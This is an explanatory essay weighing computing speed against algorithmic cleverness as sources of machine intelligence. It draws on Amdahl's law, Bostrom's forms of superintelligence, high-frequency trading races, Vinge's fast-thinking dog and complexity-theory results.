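# Physical limits on computing speed, and whether intelligence depends more on cleverness than on speed

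## What speed and cleverness mean for a thinking machine

A thinking machine, like any computer, would be a physical object. Its signals would take time to travel, its parts would wait for one another, and its circuits would give off heat. How intelligent it could become might depend mainly on its speed, meaning how quickly it completes its steps, or on its cleverness, meaning how much it achieves with each step. A step is one elementary action, such as adding two numbers. Most of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "speed", which people use for four different quantities.

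### Four meanings of speed

Clock rate is the number of ticks per second of the signal that synchronizes a chip's circuits. A 3-gigahertz chip ticks three billion times a second. Rising clock rates drove most of the gain in ordinary processors' speed from the mid-1980s until about 2004. But a chip's power consumption rises with its clock rate, and the heat became hard to remove. Manufacturers then put several processors on one chip to work in parallel.

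Serial speed is how quickly a system does steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. In long division, for example, nobody can work out the fifth digit of the answer before the fourth. A faster clock helps, but serial speed also depends on other things, because a step can take several clock cycles and the chip can sit idle while it waits for data from memory.

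Throughput is the total number of steps, or words, that a system handles per second across all its parallel work. A thousand identical processors have a thousand times the throughput of one, but the same serial speed.

Then there is the time taken to finish a task, which is usually what a user notices. For a program that runs as a single chain, it is a simple product:

running time = number of steps × ticks per step × length of a tick

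A 3-gigahertz chip takes four seconds to run six billion steps at two ticks each. When the work runs in parallel, the time also depends on how well the job divides. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 study guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses the example of looking for one fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a little faster than one, unless they found a good way to divide the search. With a long list of separate facts to find, the ten people would roughly keep up with the fast searcher, because together they have ten times the throughput of one person.

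### Latency, bandwidth and light delay

Computers spend much of their time moving data, and the speed of that movement depends on both latency and bandwidth. Latency is the delay between asking for something, such as a number from memory or an answer from another chip, and getting it. Bandwidth is how much data moves per second once it is flowing. With an empty garden hose, latency is the wait between opening the tap and seeing water at the far end, and bandwidth is the litres per minute after that. Ten hoses side by side have ten times the bandwidth of one but the same latency.

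Engineers can add bandwidth in the same way, with more wires and more memory chips, so it has grown much faster than latency has shrunk. From the early 1980s to the early 2000s, latency in processors, memory, networks and disks improved by a factor of at most 1.2 to 1.4 in the time it took bandwidth to double. Part of the reason was that processor chips grew larger over those years, so signals had about twice as far to go across them.

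Distance matters because information cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The part of latency set by this limit is called the light delay. In the late 1960s the computer scientist Grace Hopper gave her colleagues foot-long pieces of wire to show why fast computers needed small parts. Light travels 10 centimetres during one tick of a 3-gigahertz chip, so a signal that must go out and return within the tick can reach at most 5 centimetres away. In practice its range is shorter, because signals in wires and glass travel more slowly than light in a vacuum. A question takes at least a microsecond, or 3,000 ticks, to reach a machine 300 metres away. Sending one halfway round the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, about 200 million ticks.

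Inside a single computer, light delay is usually the smaller part of the wait. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) puts the time to read from standard memory chips at roughly 10 to 100 nanoseconds, or 30 to 300 clock cycles at 3 gigahertz. Light could travel 3 to 30 metres in that time, but the memory is only centimetres from the processor, so most of the delay comes from the electronics. Engineers can try to improve the electronics, but they can reduce light delay only by putting things closer together.

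### Cleverness as results per step

Cleverness means how much a system achieves per step, whether through better algorithms (the procedures it follows) or better learned knowledge. Searching a sorted list shows how much a better algorithm can help. Finding one name in an alphabetical list of a million by checking from the top takes half a million checks on average. A computer can instead look at the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat with what remains. This takes at most twenty checks, because a million halves down to one in about twenty rounds. For a billion names, the halving method needs thirty.

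A faster machine can make up for a poor method only when the problem is small enough. On a computer a thousand times faster, the top-to-bottom method wins for short lists. At around 30,000 names, the two methods take about the same time. At a million, the slow computer with the better method finishes about 25 times sooner, and its lead keeps growing as the list gets longer. In the formula above, speed shortens the tick and cleverness cuts the number of steps, and for many problems the largest gains come from cutting steps.

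Two features of this example matter for thinking machines. Halving works only if the list is already sorted, so part of its efficiency comes from earlier work that speeds up every search. Halving is also harder to divide among processors than checking every name. A million processors could each check one name at the same time, but each round of halving depends on the round before. At best, a thousand processors can cut the list into 1,001 pieces per round instead of two, which reduces twenty rounds to two. A thousandfold increase in hardware therefore makes the search only ten times faster.

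Results per step are easy to compare when both methods reach the same result, but much harder to compare when one system solves a problem that another never would, however long it ran. *Superintelligence 5* makes the related point that a mind's speed can be multiplied by a given factor, but there is no obvious way to do the same with its quality.

### Amdahl's law

When only part of a task gets faster, the rest limits the overall gain. The standard version of this argument goes back to *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967), which challenged the expectation that the next big advances in computing would come from linking many processors together. For about ten years, some 40% of the instructions that computers executed had gone on "data management housekeeping", which seemed to be serial by nature. Amdahl, a computer designer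 at IBM, thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. The housekeeping alone would therefore limit the gain from parallel work to between five and seven times. Because processors also have to coordinate, he estimated that two sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only 1.8 times the performance.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name appears in textbooks and in course notes such as UMSL's *Moore's Law*, from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. If P is the share of a task that can run in parallel and N is the number of processors, the task runs faster by a factor of

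S(N) = 1 / ((1 − P) + P / N)

As N grows, the term P/N shrinks towards nothing and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − P). Take a ten-hour job in which one hour of work is strictly serial, so that P is 0.9:

| Processors | Hours to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.009 | 9.9 |

If a tenth of a task cannot be sped up, no machine can finish it more than ten times sooner. A ten-hour job with one such hour takes at least an hour, however many processors work on it. The same limit applies outside computing. If a tenth of a biologist's project is waiting for cells to grow, even infinitely fast thinking about the rest would shorten the project by at most a factor of ten.

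The formula assumes that the task stays the same size. Builders of massively parallel computers objected in 1988 that people with a bigger machine generally give it a bigger problem, and that the serial part often hardly grows. A machine with 100 processors that spends a tenth of its running time on the serial part does about 90 times as much work as one processor would in the same time. Both calculations are right, but Amdahl's applies when someone wants a particular answer sooner, and the later one when they want more answers or an answer to a larger question.

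### Neural networks, training and use

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made up of a great many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, an adjustable number that sets how much that input counts. It then adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the total and sends the outcome on. Engineers arrange the units in layers. The first layer works on the input, each later layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last layer produces the answer. A machine can compute all the units in a layer at once because they do not need one another's results, but it has to compute the layers in order.

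During training, a computer gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the right output is the next token, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. The computer repeats this over vast amounts of text, often for weeks. During inference, when people use the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed.

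The difference between serial speed and throughput is clear at this stage. Ma and Patterson explain that a language model reads its whole input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. Engineers therefore measure both the wait for the first token and the wait for the complete answer. In the simplest version of the method, a network of 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens has to run 100,000 layers one after another. Extra chips can shorten the time each layer takes or serve more users at once, but they do not reduce the number of layers that must run in sequence.

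A network's cleverness lies largely in its weights. Two networks of the same size need the same number of steps to write a sentence, but one may write a far better sentence because it was trained better. Training resembles sorting the list in the search example, since it takes an enormous number of steps but is done once and makes every later step more useful. Speed therefore contributes to cleverness, because a faster computer allows more training, which produces a more capable network.

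### From Good to the present

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good expected computers to reach perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate. But by his figures the human cortex has some five billion neurons with thousands of connections each, and the brain works in parallel on a scale that no computer then approached. He thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel" too, although he allowed that a machine built from reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain does.

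Good wrote that in chess the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy and the human in imagination, but that much of this imagination could be reduced to routine, since ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. A machine of his day could already store the ten million statements that he took as the most a person could learn in a lifetime, but he considered it hard to find the right one at the right moment. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use a large artificial neural network that learned from experience, much as a child does.

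In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. He illustrated the contrast with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and complained that most speculation was about the weak kind. His own forecast, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, rested largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He also reported on a 1992 workshop about building a thinking machine, where participants generally agreed that algorithms were central to minds but disagreed widely about how much raw computing a brain does. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while others suspected that they might fall short by a factor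 of ten billion.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, divided superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms, which *Superintelligence 5* likens to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones. The choice between speed and quality has since become a practical one for companies that run AI models. Ma and Patterson describe "reasoning" models, which write out a long series of intermediate thoughts before they answer. These extra steps improve the answers but make the user wait longer, so the speed of the hardware limits how much quality can be gained within an acceptable wait.

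Views on where this leads mostly fall into three groups. Some people think speed matters most, because a fast enough mind has time for almost anything. Others think cleverness matters more, because extra steps are worth little to a mind that does not know how to use them. A third group expects experiments, factories and human decisions to limit progress, because thinking has to wait for them.

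## The case that speed matters most

The argument for speed is that a machine as clever as an able person, but a thousand times faster, would beat every person at any purely mental job with a deadline. It could do so without having any idea that a person could not have had. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument, though he thought other advantages of machines might matter even more.

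### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom used "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many broad fields. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a "quality superintelligence" as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compared its advantage to the one people have over other animals.

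Bostrom's simplest example of the speed form is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as the original does. In a passage from his 2014 book, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he wrote that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the brain's speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

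At a thousandfold speedup, a mind gets 1,000 days of subjective time, measured by how much thinking it does, in each calendar day. That is nearly three years. The advantage over a human employee is even larger, because a machine need not sleep or take weekends off. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the machine's 24,000 hours of thought in one day equal about twelve years of work.

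| Speedup | Subjective time in one day | Clock time for a four-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 35 hours |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 2 minutes |

In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which has the same title as his later book, Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one. But the speed of one part does not show how fast a whole mind could run. Bostrom also called human brain power "arguably" the chief factor limiting the pace of civilization. The case for speed depends heavily on that premise, because if a shortage of thinking holds up science and technology, faster thinking speeds up both.

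A thousand ordinary minds would do as much thinking per day as one mind running a thousand times faster, but their numbers help only on work that divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5* adds that groups spend effort on communication and can be slow to react. A company may be far cleverer than any one employee when it designs its procedures over several months, but when somebody steals chewing gum from one of its shops, it can respond no faster than the employee who is there. The main advantage of a group is that its members know different things and approach problems differently. One fast mind could partly make up for this by trying different approaches one after another.

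### A company with fifty years in every year

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, tried to estimate how much extra speed would help AI research by imagining three companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, with about 4,000 staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff, none above today's median ability, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's best, who think fifty times faster and so each do fifty years of work in the year.

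Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of a year or less. They argued that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should improve its algorithms at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and more probably about twenty times. Anyone who expects little from SlowCorp but also little gain from AutomatedCorp has to explain why extra speed would happen to stop helping at the speed today's researchers work.

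One possible explanation is that AI companies already have roughly the right balance of researchers and computing power, and fast researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water gains almost nothing. Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that this would make a big difference, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and researchers have kept finding uses for it.

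Their estimate is a guess, and it assumes changes in the number and quality of researchers as well as their speed. Even so, much of the result comes from speed. They assumed that research output in a large company grows so much more slowly than headcount that having fifty times as many people is worth only about as much as making everyone three times as fast. They applied no such discount to the fifty-fold increase in speed.

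### Time compression

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked at faster computing in general, whether or not it produces a mind. He called reducing the time a computation takes "time compression". He pointed out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, so speed has value only because some things get faster relative to others.

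The most familiar gain from speed is productivity, since a faster process produces more per hour or frees time for something else. Speed also matters when a result is useful only if it comes before some other event. Japan's earthquake warning system, for example, detects the first tremors and stops trains before the damaging waves arrive. A weather forecast is useful if it takes a few hours to compute but useless if it takes years. Sandberg noted that such gains often come in jumps. Computers became fast enough to drive a car in natural surroundings around 2006, and more speed after that could improve the driving but could not repeat that jump.

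Faster computing also brings discoveries forward. Sandberg took from Bostrom the idea that a discovery is worth only the benefit of having the answer sooner than it would otherwise have come. A machine that finds a cure ten years early therefore contributes only the benefit of having the cure for those ten years, though that may be enormous. Because computers keep improving, it can even be better to delay a very long calculation and run it on a faster machine.

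Speed contributes most directly to intelligence through feedback. Someone who steers a boat and reacts too late will turn too far, correct too far the other way, and swing from side to side. With quicker reactions, the same person holds a steady course. Sandberg called this change a "cybernetic feedback shift" (cybernetics is the study of control and feedback). Past a certain speed, a useless controller becomes reliable without learning anything new. The reverse happens when the system being controlled speeds up and the controller does not. An empire, for example, falls apart if a rebellious province can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive.

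Many of the risks in Sandberg's paper follow from that reversal. People may lose control of processes that run faster than they can observe, and automatic safeguards catch only the problems their designers foresaw. When the fastest competitor takes everything, everyone has a reason to skimp on safety and quality. Speed also leaves less time to deliberate. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just enough time for a telephone call, but it takes only about 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Quick decisions can close off options people would later have preferred. A person or institution can also absorb only so much change before becoming something else.

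Sandberg also pointed out that faster computing cannot remove the need to wait for enough information to justify a decision. Once computers are fast, waiting for that information is usually the slowest part of making the decision. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier. Traders who stopped to check the message would have lost their place in the queue, so it was more profitable to act first.

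### Faster without being smarter

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern applied the argument to language models. He wrote that even if these systems never become much more intelligent than people, they could become much faster, because no law of nature limits thinking to human speed. He listed about ten ways to reduce the delay, including smaller models, shorter intermediate reasoning, and chips built to run one particular model. He would not have been surprised if all of them combined cut a programming task that then took 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. At that speed, a computer could write and run a new program in less time than a message takes to reach a distant machine and return.

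Gwern also argued that speed, precision and intelligence can substitute for one another when a system controls something. A crude robot arm can do surprising things if its controller corrects it every millisecond. A robot with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors without any insight into its opponent, because it sees which shape the human hand is forming and chooses the one that beats it. DeepMind's program AlphaStar could control its units in the video game StarCraft so quickly that researchers limited its speed to make the contest more interesting, a limit that nobody would impose on a real adversary.

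These examples are weaker evidence about intelligence in general because in each one the fast system already has an adequate method and competes against something that reacts more slowly. Gwern acknowledged that speed can be a poor substitute for intelligence at the extremes, since a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of missing speed. He also doubted that anyone would often need a complicated program in 10 milliseconds rather than 50.

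### High-frequency trading

Financial markets provide the best-measured case in which speed matters more than cleverness. When the price of a contract that tracks American shares jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related shares elsewhere become out of date, and a firm that acts before the sellers withdraw those offers can buy at the old price. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The opportunity is obvious to every firm that follows the market, so firms compete only to reach the exchange first.

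Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how common these contests are. Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so they can't be used to identify races. The three economists instead used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, including its replies to firms whose orders arrived too late. Their data covered about 2.2 billion messages on the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015, all timed by a single clock as they reached the exchange.

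They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price and some succeeded while others failed. The first two messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first. They set that window by adding the exchange's response time, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction they saw from any trading firm, 29 microseconds, and capped it at 500 microseconds.

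The average share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46, roughly one two-thousandth of a blink. Each share's races took up an average total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races and had 87% of the losses, as one would expect if only a few firms are fast enough to compete and chance often decides among them. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

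The average race was worth only about £2, but the economists estimated that the races added up to £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

But the study cannot show that speed beats cleverness in trading as a whole, because it counted only races in which everyone already knew what to do. Nearly four-fifths of the value traded in the largest shares was traded outside those races. The advantage of speed also depends on how exchanges process orders. They handle orders one at a time in order of arrival, so even a microsecond's lead decides who gets the trade. If an exchange instead collected orders over a short interval and processed them together, a tiny lead would give almost no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that removing these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

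Delay matters for language models too. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in the fighting game *Street Fighter* and in simulated trading. The researchers made the models faster by shrinking them or storing their weights with fewer digits, both of which lower the quality of the answers. In the fighting game, a model that responded 20% faster consistently beat its slower opponents, even if it chose worse moves. In both settings, however, extra speed improved results only until the models became too inaccurate. In trading, small models often misread the price patterns, and their bad decisions cancelled out the advantage of acting early. The simulation gave faster models better prices by design, so the trading result shows how speed and accuracy trade off under that rule but does not measure what speed would earn in a real market.

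According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, slow step-by-step reasoning produces better decisions but cannot keep up where trades happen in microseconds. Because neither speed nor careful reasoning is enough alone, one solution is to let a fast system handle routine cases and pass the difficult ones to a slower system.

### Where more speed does not help

One objection to the case for speed, based on Amdahl's law, is that faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a job. Even if thinking takes up 99% of the time a project needs, a mind a thousand times faster finishes it only about 91 times sooner. A fast mind could reduce the waiting by planning more carefully or by choosing projects that involve little of it, so the objection weakens the case for speed but doesn't refute it. How much it weakens the case depends on how much waiting the most valuable projects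 involve.

A more basic objection is that extra time helps only a mind that would eventually solve the problem, and Vinge's fast dog would not. Even when a method would eventually work, the time it needs may grow too quickly as the problem gets larger. If a puzzle consists of yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try every combination, each additional choice doubles the work. A thousandfold speedup then lets a mind handle only about ten more choices, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024.

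In a lecture on Bostrom's ideas, the computer scientist Wilks (2019) said it was hard to connect speed as such with any advance in a program's intelligence. He argued that to recognize patterns, a program needs a large memory it can search efficiently, and that raw speed can always be increased with more parallel hardware. His point about memory is serious, and it matches Good's worry about finding the right fact at the right moment. But more parallel hardware increases throughput but not serial speed, which Bostrom's fast mind has and a larger group of slow minds lacks.

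Supporters of speed can answer with Bostrom's distinction between the tasks that a form of superintelligence can do directly and those it can do indirectly, by first creating something better suited to them. He thought that the three forms differed in their direct reach but had the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. On this view, a human-level mind with a thousand subjective years per calendar year could use some of them to work out how to build a cleverer mind.

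This answer assumes that a mind like ours would find the design if it had long enough. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out by hand any program that a computer can run. But inventing a program is much harder than carrying it out, and speed alone doesn't guarantee that a person could do it. Bostrom himself wrote in 2009 that better mental architecture and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power, although their effects were harder to predict.

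## The case that cleverness matters more

Arguments that cleverness matters more than speed often start with Vinge's thought experiment about running a dog's mind on a fast computer. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight, and he clearly expected that it would not. He added that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up, in which case the rewiring would supply something that speed could not.

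### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argued against the idea of a "singularity", in which a machine redesigns itself and becomes exponentially more intelligent. Supporters of the idea often point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue. Walsh, a computer scientist, replied that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh also doubted that a higher clock rate could replace the years of experience and training that human intelligence takes. But he agreed that faster computers had helped AI by letting programs learn more quickly and from more data, and he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

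Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered that the argument is speculation until someone can simulate a dog's brain accurately and train it for thousands of years. Animals have learned some sign language and simple arithmetic, and a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours. Some people who lack most of the usual brain tissue have near-normal abilities, which suggested to him that particular brain structures matter less than they seem to. He also gave the example of the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if it ran faster. And since most IQ tests are timed, a faster mind would score higher.

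Yampolskiy is right that the dog is only a thought experiment, but his examples give little support to the idea that speed matters more. A faster 286 can recognize speech only if somebody has written a speech program for it, and the dog lacks the equivalent of that program. People with missing brain tissue still had human genes and grew up among other people. Thousands of years of chess lessons would change the dog's brain, so any chess it learned would come from training, and it would need a teacher who could keep up with it. The point about IQ tests is the weakest, because a time limit matters only for questions that a person could eventually answer. In earlier work, Yampolskiy himself wrote that better hardware mostly speeds a system up, while new algorithms make it better at improving itself.

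Walsh's argument also has a gap, because the case for speed starts from a human-level mind, which can already play chess, read, and write down what it learns. The dog suggests that some minds lack something speed cannot supply, but it counts against the case for speed only if some problems are as far beyond us as chess is beyond a dog. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thought this plausible. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he saw no good reason to think humans are close to the top of the scale.

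### When the work doubles with each choice

Extra speed also helps little on problems where the work grows very quickly with size. In the puzzle of yes-or-no choices, for example, a thousandfold speedup adds only about ten choices. A better algorithm can add far more. Trying every combination of n choices takes 2^n steps, so a machine that does a billion steps per second can handle 40 choices in about 18 minutes. With an algorithm that needs only 2^(n/2) steps, the same machine can handle 80 in the same time.

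| Choices settled in 18 minutes | 2^n steps | 2^(n/2) steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 40 | 80 |
| 1,000 times faster | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 60 | 120 |

To reach 80 choices by speed alone, the first program would need a machine a trillion times faster.

Algorithms of this kind exist. Suppose a clerk has 40 unpaid invoices and wants to know whether any set of them adds up exactly to a payment that has just arrived. There are about a trillion sets to try. A faster method splits the invoices into two piles of 20 and makes a sorted list of the million or so possible totals for each pile. A single pass through both lists then shows whether a total from one plus a total from the other equals the payment. This takes several million steps instead of a trillion, although the computer needs enough memory to hold both lists.

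Walsh made a broader argument from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with a problem whose work grows faster than exponentially. No amount of power can solve an undecidable problem, meaning one that no program can answer correctly in every case, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. These limits apply to clever machines as well as fast ones.

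An algorithm whose work grows more slowly is not always faster in practice. In the puzzle 3-SAT, a solver must choose true or false for each of n variables so that every condition on a list holds, and each condition involves at most three variables. For more than twenty years, computer scientists assumed that the work must grow exponentially with n even with the best method, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, an AI model at OpenAI proved it false by finding an algorithm whose work grows more slowly than any exponential. But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. On any 3-SAT puzzle that a computer could store, a thousandfold speedup helps more than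 this algorithm does.

### Ways round hard problems

Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that almost every step is doubtful in the argument some sceptics have made from complexity, that no machine could get far ahead of people. The writer Ramez Naam, one of these sceptics, reasoned that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, so a smarter machine would solve only slightly bigger ones, and each improvement to its own design would take more work than the last.

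Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. A program can also make random guesses and check them, or exploit patterns in the data it usually receives. Sometimes it is easier to change the problem, for example by putting white lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly to follow.

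Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. As problems get larger, the work may grow at the same rate for two machines even though one is thousands of times faster, and a machine that can use more computers can go further still. In competition, even a small advantage can decide the outcome. In 2016, the chess program Komodo's rating and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating implied that Komodo would win about 94% of their games. Gwern calculated that, at that rate, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

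Gwern's reply seriously weakens the idea that hard problems would keep machines close to human level. But most of the ways around hard problems that Gwern listed, such as approximation and specialization, are better methods, so they support the case for cleverness rather than speed. They also do not work on every problem. Cryptographers, for example, deliberately base codes on problems with no known shortcut.

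Recent experience mostly supports Gwern. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of their size, such as n² or n³, and NP is the set whose answers it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, so that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI and other advances had already brought most of the benefits people would expect if P and NP were the same, while codes had stayed unbroken.

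### A patient person with pencil and paper

Cleverness might also reduce to speed and memory. In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. One version, the universal Turing machine, can run any program that any other computer can. Bostrom (1997), in the mailing-list message *Genius dogs*, pointed out that a person of normal intelligence could do the same with enough scrap paper, time and patience. If a superintelligent machine only runs a program, a person could carry out every step of its thinking by hand. Someone who worked fast enough and had enough paper would have the same abilities as the machine, so any difference in quality between them would be due to speed and memory.

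Bostrom then proposed doing it with twenty poodles. A trainer would teach them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, and then copy their brains into an enormous computer. The simulated dogs would run up and down a simulated tape, carrying out one simple instruction at a time. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority answer would count, and any dog that disagreed would get a simulated electric shock. If the tape contained a program for a genius, the dogs together would do the work of a genius.

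Bostrom meant his recipe partly as a joke, but it shows why universality does not help the case for speed much. The poodles would not understand what they were doing, so the cleverness would be in the program. Somebody would have to find that program first, as they would for a patient person with a pencil. Bostrom guessed that a general program for intelligence might be simple enough to memorize, but even a short program can be very hard to discover. Yampolskiy wrote that some experts consider the human level special because people are universal in Turing's sense, but a group of well-trained dogs following Bostrom's recipe would be universal too.

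Time is another problem. In an essay for the Foresight Institute, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall estimated that running an AI program with pencil and paper would probably be a quadrillion times slower than running it on a computer. At that rate, one second of the program's thinking would take a person about 32 million years. Even someone working a million times faster would need about 32 years.

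Memory matters as well. A person can keep only four or five things in mind at once and would have to look up everything else on paper. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern imagined an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to use them. The ant might in some sense come to understand human civilization, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and it is unclear how the ant would have learned to use them. Universality is about what a mind could do with unlimited time and paper. No real mind has either, so a mind that needs a quadrillion times fewer steps than another can do things the other never will.

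### Ceilings on cleverness

Cleverness can't increase without limit either. Storrs Hall proposed measuring it as a system's intelligence, with speed included, divided by the number of steps it does per second. He applied this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in the language by following written rules. Suppose the rules make up an AI program that keeps rewriting itself to be more efficient, while the man keeps working at the same pace. If intelligence per step could rise forever, the man would eventually run the program as fast as a human thinks, and then faster. Since that is impossible, intelligence per step must have an upper bound.

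The argument doesn't establish how high the bound is, and it could be far above any existing brain or computer. For some tasks, though, the limit is easy to calculate. Nineteen yes-or-no questions can tell apart at most 2^19, or 524,288, names. Any method that relies on such questions therefore needs at least twenty to be sure of finding one name among a million, and searching a sorted list by halves never needs more than twenty.

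In November 2026, AI models proved a much less obvious limit, which concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table. If the top row of a small table is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, there is one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses a table with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

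A table with 13 rows and 13 columns gives more than six billion products. The determinant has a shortcut, which is to subtract multiples of one row from another until everything below the diagonal is zero and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. For the 13-row table, this takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The subtractions leave the determinant unchanged because its minus signs make the extra products they introduce cancel out. The permanent has no minus signs, so the same subtractions generally change its value. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a conjecture now written as VP ≠ VNP.

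Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that Valiant was right. Any method that only adds and multiplies needs a number of steps that grows faster than every fixed power of the table's size. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow gave the bound from Anthropic's proof as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) for a table with n rows, where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. The number of steps in the best known method roughly doubles with each extra row. For 1,000 rows, that method takes more than 2^1000 steps, while the bound is about three million if the constant is 1. Much better methods may still exist, but none of them will need as few steps as computing the determinant does.

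The theorem does not show that P and NP differ, because it covers only methods limited to adding and multiplying. Ordinary computers can also work on the individual digits of a number, and Fortnow noted that the limited methods could be much weaker. Still, those methods include no efficient way to compute the permanent, so no mind could find one among them.

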